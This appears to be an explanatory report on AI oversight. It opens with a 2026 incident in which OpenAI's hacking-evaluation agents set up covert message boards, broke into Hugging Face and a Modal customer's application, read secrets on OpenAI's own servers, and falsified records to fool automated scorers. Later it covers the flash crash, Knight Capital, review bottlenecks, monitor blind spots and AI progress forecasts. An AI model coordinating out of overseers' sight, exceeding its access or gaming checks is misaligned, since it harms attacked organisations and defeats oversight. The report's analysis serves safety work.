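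By the second visit, they had the records of about 285 agents, which turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set of roughly 1,300 covered a little over 90%. They discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of these records, in about 7% of cases. All the falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the automated scorer, but they can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with these findings unless the two reports are about different records.

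Reading the messages and files alone would take a person about 146 days, at one message a minute for eight hours a day, so the investigators relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught the model making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. The broad facts, such as the number of messages and the course of the attack, seem solid because they rest on the message board itself and on OpenAI's separate timeline. The account of why agents acted as they did is less certain.

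### Ten weeks of warning

The message board of July was not the first. The main events, from the two reports and OpenAI's summary, were these:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using a message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
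| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident. Its repairs also wipe the message board |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 9 July | Agents break into an application that belongs to a customer of Modal, a cloud company |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access, until Hugging Face locks them out |
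| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| 19 July | An alert about other suspicious activity leads OpenAI to start stopping the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |

OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, 8 days and 7 hours after the first break-in at Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. Staff began to stop the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. The wait for the alert therefore made up 97% of the time between the first break-in and the start of the shutdown. The alert concerned a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days.

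In the remaining five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of one of OpenAI's own servers. If an alert had sounded at the first break-in, staff responding at the same speed would have begun stopping runs at about 10:12 on 11 July, nearly six hours before the agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the attacking agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment for a reason unrelated to oversight. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process killed them. Otherwise, Hugging Face might have faced the full group for another day.

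Earlier in the timeline, a different part of the loop failed. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access, but the company took nearly eight weeks to stop the runs. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, responders noticed the activity and traced it to agents on a message board. They understood much of it, so the failure was in the decision to let the run continue.

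The response on 5 July was quick but dealt with only part of the problem. After finding that somebody had taken over a server, staff closed the weakness and restarted the evaluations two days later. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the decision weren't aware of the message board or of how much the communication mattered, though the information existed elsewhere in the company. Wiping the board also left the models unchanged. Agents built a new board in less than a day, running on a model that had been in training while the old board existed.

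OpenAI monitors the written reasoning of many of its models, but those monitors weren't running on these evaluations. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using lessons from this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how they would handle the next one. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident, and it now expects staff to halt a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the run of 27 June if somebody had classed the alert as severe.

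### Unforeseen or overlooked

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, has listed five things she got wrong at the start. She assumed that a few agents were involved, but there were 1,200. She thought that talk of agents "leaving notes" might be a garbled reference to something ordinary, but she found several working message boards. She expected the agents to be seeking the answers to their tasks. She didn't expect them to give up their own chances for the group, or to go to such lengths to falsify records.

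She studies AI risk professionally and already knew that an incident had happened, yet she still underestimated it, so she probably wouldn't have predicted it beforehand. But her list is evidence about only one person, and it mostly shows that she lacked facts OpenAI hadn't yet published. Someone who had seen the message board in May would not have made the first two mistakes.

Cotra also expects that within six months, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company. She bases this partly on how much worse the incident was than those known half a year earlier. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and by her own account her earlier expectations were far off, although each time she had not been concerned enough.

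In February 2025, 17 months before the incident, Hammond and colleagues gave general warnings about swarm attacks, correlated failures and new abilities that arise from groups. But they listed more than 30 dangers in all, without predicting which would come first or when, so a company couldn't have used the list to decide whether to stop a particular run.

OpenAI had more specific evidence, although it looked at much of it only afterwards. It had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes that they generalised this to unofficial channels. It searched the records of one training run that contributed to the main model and found that serious unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both risen sharply as training went on. ExploitGym had estimated that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible to solve in the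 intended way. It was therefore predictable that persistent agents would look for ways to cheat and try to contact each other if they could.

The details were much less predictable. On 8 July, agents started two message boards about five hours apart. The second quickly became far more popular, and nobody has established why. No one could have worked out in advance which agent would find the first way into Hugging Face, or that hundreds would follow within hours. Such group behaviour may be impossible to forecast in practice, for the same reason that the spread in the ten-agent example depends on agent B.

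OpenAI didn't need such a forecast to justify stopping the run. By 27 June its staff knew that agents it had meant to isolate were communicating and reaching parts of its network that they shouldn't, which was reason enough whether the next group had 12 members or 1,200. Hindsight makes the signal look clearer than it was, and OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts turned out to be nothing. But the company says that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response. The size and form of the attack were a surprise, but it seems to have happened mostly because OpenAI failed to act on what its staff had already seen.

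## Systems that act faster than people can respond

OpenAI took more than a week to link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and a more attentive company could have stopped them sooner. Some systems do so much in a few minutes, or a fraction of a second, that even attentive overseers would respond too late.

### Three sources of speed

A system can outpace its overseers because each action is very fast, because many copies act at once, or because it keeps working while people sleep. In each case, the amount it does before anyone intervenes is

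actions completed = rate of action × oversight delay

In the earlier example, overseers took 175 minutes to stop an agent that was deleting files. If it deleted a file every two seconds, it would have deleted 5,250 by then. This number is also the speed differential, the ratio of the agent's speed to its overseers' response speed.

A thousand copies of such an agent carry out 30,000 actions a minute. If a person needs a minute to review each action, the company would need 30,000 reviewers on duty at all times. If each reviewer worked a 40-hour week, it would have to employ about 126,000 of them.

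AI agents' ability to work without rest mainly lengthens the delay before people respond to a problem. If an agent that takes one action every two seconds goes wrong at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, it completes 113,400 actions. The company could prevent this delay by paying someone to be on call at weekends. But a thousand such agents would complete as many actions in under four minutes, when an on-call engineer might still be logging in.

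Most of an agent's actions, such as opening a file, are harmless, so these totals overstate the danger. But there are still too many actions for people to check each one by hand.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have the longest record of this problem. On 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then rebounded, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staff of two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC.

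At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. The program set its rate of selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

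This rule could create a feedback loop. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next, and if they exchanged 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500. But volume also rises when traders quickly pass the same contracts among themselves, so higher volume didn't necessarily mean that more people wanted to keep what the program was selling.

Over the next 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts. Fast trading firms and long-term investors bought some of them. Other traders bought E-minis and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts in this period, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000.

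By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. They do this when a chain of sell orders would push the price outside a preset range, which was 6 index points, or about half a percent, in either direction. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market reopened at 2:45:33 with an auction, and prices steadied and began to recover. Nobody can know whether they would have recovered anyway, but the timing suggests that the pause helped. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is happening but long enough for programs to place new buy orders. The fund company's program kept selling until 2:51, after prices had begun to rise.

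Many individual shares were still falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. As a safeguard, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share after a sharp move, but other exchanges did not. CME Group reports that orders for shares in the consulting firm Accenture went to other exchanges, and the price reached one cent at 2:47:54. CME owns the futures exchange, so it had an interest in drawing attention to problems elsewhere. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that regulators suspected early on that slowing trading on one exchange had made matters worse. By 3:08, most prices were close to where they had been before the crash.

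High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, were obvious suspects. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined every E-mini trade during market hours on the day of the crash and the three days before. It classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because they traded constantly but held few contracts. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they were unlikely to absorb an order for 75,000. The relation between their trading and price changes was the same during the crash as on the previous days.

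Shortly before the pause, fast traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts while prices dropped further. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it. The more cautious published version describes how their trading moved with prices, without saying which caused the other.

A tester who had watched these trading programs from Monday to Wednesday could have predicted quite well how they would trade on Thursday, but would still have failed to predict the crash, because the crash also depended on a large seller, a shortage of buyers and the links between markets.

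### Price moves shorter than a human reaction

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) looked for price moves that, unlike the flash crash, were too short for people to watch. They note that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and that people generally need about a second to notice a danger and physically react. At the time, one company was launching a chip that could prepare a trade in 740 nanoseconds, nearly 900,000 times faster than the grandmaster recognises checkmate.

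The researchers searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8%, lasting under 1.5 seconds, in which the price changed at least ten times in the same direction. They found 18,520, an average of at least a dozen per trading day across all the shares they studied. Two of their examples lasted 25 milliseconds each. Moves lasting between 100 and 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those between 900 and 1,000 milliseconds.

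The sizes of price moves lasting longer than a second closely followed a power law, as price movements often do. The pattern broke down when the researchers included shorter moves. They interpret this as a change from a market of people and machines to one in which only machines can react. Very fast programs have to be simple, so they have few strategies to choose from. In the researchers' model, programs that use the last three price moves have 16 strategies between them. If 100 programs compete, many will share a strategy and buy or sell at the same moment.

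The price moves are well documented, but their cause is much less certain. Price data don't show who traded, and Johnson and colleagues accept that other explanations may fit. Golub, Keane and Poon proposed one in 2012, based on the US rules for routing orders between exchanges. Those rules protected only the best price on each exchange. A trader could use an "intermarket sweep order" to sell on one exchange at worse and worse prices without waiting, as long as they also sent orders to take the best prices on other exchanges.

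Suppose buyers want 100 shares at $10.00 and another 100 at each cent below that. A single sweep order to sell 1,100 shares would push the price down ten times, to $9.90, a fall of 1%. Johnson and colleagues would count this as a crash, although a person could have placed the order and no crowd of similar programs was involved.

If crowding is the main cause, a market needs more varied trading programs, but if the main cause is sweep orders, regulators could change the routing rules. Either way, no one could have intervened during a fall that lasted 25 milliseconds.

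### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States. In the summer of 2012 it installed new software on seven of the eight servers that handled certain customer orders, and nobody noticed that the eighth still had the old version. On 1 August, a setting meant for the new software reactivated a disused function on the eighth server. The server then kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' requests. The SEC found in 2013 that the firm had made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders, and had lost more than $460 million.

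Knight's staff had time to act, but they didn't understand what was wrong. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made the old function run there too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned an error, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but hadn't connected it to the system that sent orders. The firm ended up with unwanted positions worth more than $6 billion.

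### Reviewing work that AI has written

The consequences of speed are less dramatic when AI produces work for people to check. At software companies, a programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before anyone merges it into the shared program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper's main estimate of AI's own effect is smaller, about 1.5 times, but reviewers had to deal with the whole increase.

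Because more people were also submitting changes, the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. People wrote review comments on 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%.

People did more reviewing in total after the change. There were 310 pull requests for every 100 before it, so the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose faster, from about 11 to 99.

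It is hard to tell whether quality suffered. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and the share they merged fell only from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is weak evidence because the company had made approval easier. Reversals are better evidence, but they happen only when somebody finds the fault. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and developers find and reverse half of them. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% and developers find and reverse only a quarter of them, the reversal rate is still 2%.

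He and colleagues give further reasons for caution. Developers may have used AI for safer changes, and reversals don't capture code that works now but will be hard to maintain. Pull requests that fixed bugs also grew 2.6-fold per developer, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, which the data support, but they can't rule out a slower decline.

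This was one company with unlimited spending on AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. For changes that did, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. Among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already lower than that of other contributors in early 2024, at about 50%, so AI agents explain only part of the difference.

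Using AI to review code may not relieve people as much as companies hope. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review had at least as much difficulty keeping up as those who didn't. The teams with the most work may have been the first to adopt it, which would hide a real benefit. Some companies have stopped trying to keep up. The software firm StrongDM, for example, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

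### Halts and limits set in advance

People who can't decide quickly enough during an event can make some decisions beforehand. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of stock exchanges, which choose in calm conditions the level at which trading will stop. After the flash crash, the SEC approved trading halts, or circuit breakers, for every US exchange. If a share moved 10% within five minutes, all the exchanges had to stop trading it for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). This addressed the gap that had let Accenture's price keep falling.

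An automatic halt responds only to what it measures. A trading halt triggered by a 10% price move would miss most moves of around 1%, and a firm can lose a large sum across 154 stocks, as Knight did, even if few of them move by 10%. Similarly, if a harness stops any agent that deletes 100 files in a minute, an agent that deletes 99 a minute can delete more than 142,000 in a day. A lower threshold would catch that agent but would interrupt more legitimate work. Stopping an agent can also do damage, for example if it is halfway through moving customer records from one database to another.

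A halt also has to last long enough to allow a response. Five seconds was enough for trading programs already built to place orders, but an engineer who has to find out why a thousand agents are misbehaving may need hours.

Limits on what a system may do without approval work even if a problem goes undetected. Suppose a shop lets its agents refund up to £50 per customer and £5,000 a day in total. However fast they work, they can't refund more than £5,000 in a day without a person's approval. The total has to apply to all the agents together, because a thousand agents with separate £5,000 limits could refund £5 million. The harness also has to enforce the total, whereas the limit on Knight's account was not enforced. The drawback is that a customer who is owed £60 has to wait for a person.

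A system can still cause harm while staying within its limits. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) observes that trading rules restrict what a system may do but don't reveal whether the way it makes decisions has changed since the firm approved it. The shop's agents might start giving most of their refunds to fraudsters without reaching the daily limit.

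Waiting for approval can also be the more dangerous choice. If an attacker is already inside a computer network, a defence system that waits an hour for a manager to respond gives the attacker another hour to do damage. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) therefore includes urgency among five criteria for how much freedom to give an AI system. The others are how serious the consequences are, whether people can undo them, how easily people can check the result, and how exposed the system is to attackers. Ghanem cites a 2025 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which automated systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws without human help and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. This is good evidence that such systems can be useful, but somebody should still test a repair before relying on it, because the systems produced no accepted repair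 for the other 32%.

### AI systems as monitors

Only another machine can read 30,000 actions a minute as they happen. An AI monitor can run around the clock, in as many copies as the agents it watches. But if people have to review the actions it flags, they can become the bottleneck again. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand would produce 30 false alarms a minute, enough to occupy 30 reviewers full time if each alarm takes a minute to check. The company could let the monitor stop agents by itself, but then each false alarm would interrupt some work.

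A monitor may also miss the same things as the system it checks. Ghanem expresses this with a formula:

chance that a flaw escapes = (average flaw rate × average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the monitor tends to miss mistakes on the same tasks where the first system tends to make them. Suppose that one task in ten is hard, and that on hard tasks the first system makes a mistake 55% of the time and the monitor misses it 55% of the time. On all other tasks, both rates are 5%. Both rates average 10% across all tasks, so someone who assumed independent failures would expect 1% of tasks to end with an undetected mistake. The true figure is 3.25%, because most undetected mistakes occur on the hard tasks.

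Human teams have this problem too, but Ghanem argues that it will be more severe among AI systems with similar training data. Studies comparing pairs of models support the argument. Nobody has yet measured the problem in the full arrangement Ghanem worries about, in which similar models write, defend and test the same software.

Companies can reduce the overlap between an agent's blind spots and its monitor's by choosing a monitor from a different developer, although both models may have learned from much of the same public text. Conventional software that checks fixed rules doesn't share a model's blind spots, but it catches only the kinds of fault its programmers anticipated. To measure the overlap, a company could plant known flaws and compare how often the monitor misses them with how often it misses the agent's own mistakes. This works for ordinary errors, but an agent trying to avoid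 detection might behave differently.

### Actions that people can undo

Speed matters less if overseers can reverse what a system has done, because they can respond at any time before the damage becomes permanent, which may be long after the action. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and an agent deletes 113,400 files over a weekend, the company can restore them, provided that somebody notices before the backups expire and the agent couldn't delete the backups.

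The flash crash would have done more lasting harm if every trade had stood. According to CME Group, Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades more than 60% away from the market price. This protected people who had sold good shares for a cent, but someone who had sold at half price got nothing back.

Undoing many actions is also harder than undoing one. A developer can easily reverse a faulty change to a program on the day it is made. A month later, hundreds of other changes may depend on it, and a fast team of AI agents could make that many in an afternoon. Reversing the change won't recover customer data that leaked in the meantime.

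Companies can make some actions reversible by delaying their effects. A bank could let an agent arrange payments at any speed but hold the money for 24 hours, so staff could cancel a whole batch. Customers would have to accept slower payments, and the hold would need to be longer over a weekend if nobody was on duty.

Other actions, such as publishing a secret or injuring someone, can't be undone at all. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control such actions only if they can prevent or restrict them beforehand. In practice, the agent must either lack the means to act or wait for a person's approval. An agent that finishes its part in two seconds may then have to wait until Monday for someone to approve the action.

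## Uncertainty about the pace of progress

Overseers choose limits and approval rules for current AI systems. To plan a year or two ahead, they also have to estimate how much more capable the next systems will be. Researchers disagree about how fast AI has been improving, how well tests measure that progress, and how much AI will speed up AI research.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's main time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, whereas AISI's horizon for hacking uses an 80% success rate. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the average time of the people who succeeded as the task's length. METR then has the model try each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

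chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, because t/h is 0.25 and 1/(1 + 0.25) is 0.8.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean an agent can work alone for two hours. The two hours refers to how long the task takes people, and agents that succeed usually finish several times faster. A model with that horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed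 every time on another third.

The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that software can check. The people METR times are new to the project, and someone who knew it well might finish much sooner. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other kinds of task, such as self-driving and using a computer. It reports similar exponential trends outside software, but very different time horizons.

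### One year ahead at three speeds

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reports that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

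If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every T days, it will be h₀ × 2^(365/T) in a year. Starting from 16 hours, the three doubling times give very different results:

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 58 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 110 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 275 hours |

The results range from about one and a half to nearly seven 40-hour weeks of work. This is only an illustration, and 16 hours is a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026.

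A forecast of the next year's progress depends on which past period it extrapolates from. The trend since 2024 reflects current training methods, but it is based on fewer models than the longer trend and may include gains that developers can make only once. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of ability sped up around when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

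The starting value is uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 16 hours could be anything from 7 to 37 hours.

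The doubling time is more reliable because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. It could still be wrong if stronger professionals tended to take on the harder tasks, and the blogger had no data to test whether they did.

Even an accurate doubling time doesn't show that models are improving at a steady rate, because some doublings may be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted to models that were improving within the easier range would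 probably overestimate the pace of later progress.

### When the tests run out

METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, that length is beyond anything in the test, so the results show that the model has passed a certain level but not by how much. AISI's hacking tests had a similar problem with Mythos Preview.

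Near this limit, small choices about scoring have large effects. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. The gap between 11 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, which is over a year of progress at the fastest of METR's three doubling times and about two and a half years at the slowest.

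Testers can add longer tasks, but human experts have to do them first. Three experts each attempting 20 tasks of 160 hours would need 9,600 hours, or about five years of one person's work. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it will go from 16 hours to 160 in about ten months, and testers will need longer tasks again.

METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests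 for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These are only two tasks, but they bear on whether progress on tasks that are easy to check carries over to tasks that aren't. Developers can easily reward a model for correct code or math, but rewarding it for choosing a good research direction is much harder, because nobody may know for a year whether the choice was right. If progress doesn't carry over, the time horizon could keep doubling while models remain unable to do much of a researcher's job.

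### Benchmarks compared with everyday research

Companies have begun to publish how well AI performs on tasks from their own staff. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue that the benchmark trend is misleading. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

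Part of this gap was expected, because METR's testers don't know the project and an expert who does might finish up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold speedup would still leave a more than threefold difference at OpenAI, although Naam had already raised OpenAI's published figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, everyday work would trail the benchmarks by only about 20 months, assuming the horizon doubles every four months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, the horizon inside OpenAI rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend implied.

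One possible explanation is that staff give better models harder work, so success rates improve slowly even if the models are improving quickly. A benchmark avoids this because its tasks stay the same, but it leaves out most of what makes real work difficult. An overseer assessing what a model could do to a computer system would probably learn more from the benchmark, while a manager planning next year's hiring would learn more from Naam's figures.

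### What forecasters got wrong

Some people who follow AI closely have recently underestimated its progress. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted how AI would advance that year. Ten months before the predictions were due, she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative, judging by METR's time horizon.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another of the investigators, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but thezvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

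Other forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described AI that could, by about the end of 2026, complete software tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that this overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can do. The AI Futures Project had warned that benchmark tasks and real ones might differ a great deal, and it has since revised its forecasts.

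Yet thezvi judges that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic came several months earlier than in *AI 2027*. The scenario therefore had the length of real tasks growing too quickly, but research accelerating too late. Someone who checked only one of these predictions would be misled about whether to expect events sooner or later than in the scenario.

### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

Extending a trend assumes that whatever produced it will continue in much the same way. This assumption would fail if AI began to do much of the research that improves AI. Each better model would then help build the next one, and progress could speed up without more chips or human researchers.

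Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when such a process would keep accelerating. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the compute. Higher efficiency can make further improvements harder or easier to find, and it also produces more capable AI, which helps researchers find them.

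The combined strength of these effects, E, is the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1%. It has two parts:

E = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on AI capability × effect of AI capability on the rate of improvement)

The acceleration sustains itself if E is greater than 1. When efficiency doubles, the rate of improvement is multiplied by 2ᴱ, but the next doubling requires twice as much improvement. It therefore takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the last one. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones go as follows:

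| E | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 months | 16 months | 42 months | 20 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10 months | 9 months | 3 months | 6 years |

The first few doublings look similar in all three cases, so an observer with noisy measurements would have trouble telling the cases apart until well into the process. With E fixed at 1.2, the formula produces infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. No real process could do this, so E would have to fall as the process ran into limits.

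Several limits could slow progress. AI may write code quickly but choose experiments badly, so that progress still depends on a few people. Experiments also need chips, which more capable models don't supply. AI may also be able to improve only some parts of training. If two parts each account for half the cost, making one of them free would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such differences in how much AI can improve each part to cause growth spurts that later fade.

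To estimate how strong the loop is now, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They also estimate that efficiency and total research effort have both been tripling every year, which implies that doubling the effort eventually doubles efficiency. The loop would therefore sustain itself if 4.5 extra points at least doubled AI researchers' productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point, so 4.5 points would raise productivity by only about half.

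On these figures, the loop seems too weak to sustain itself, but the inputs are very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If they had used it and changed nothing else, the threshold would have fallen to about 7%, below their estimate of the current gain. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that effort may now be growing much faster than before.

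The 9% figure also relies on engineers' self-reported productivity gains, which the paper describes as rising. In a note about the work (METR, 2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Anthropic's pace

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor. It says AI doing so isn't inevitable, but could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

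METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews with staff. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main figures from the 11-week investigation. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

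Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Progress had only doubled in speed, so either they overestimated the benefit or something other than their own work, such as chip supply, was limiting research. There is good reason to suspect they overestimated, because programmers have misjudged AI's effect on their own speed before, and in May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

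Others cannot easily check METR's conclusion about the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing the details would help other developers move faster. He also agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said the exact amount was hard to determine.

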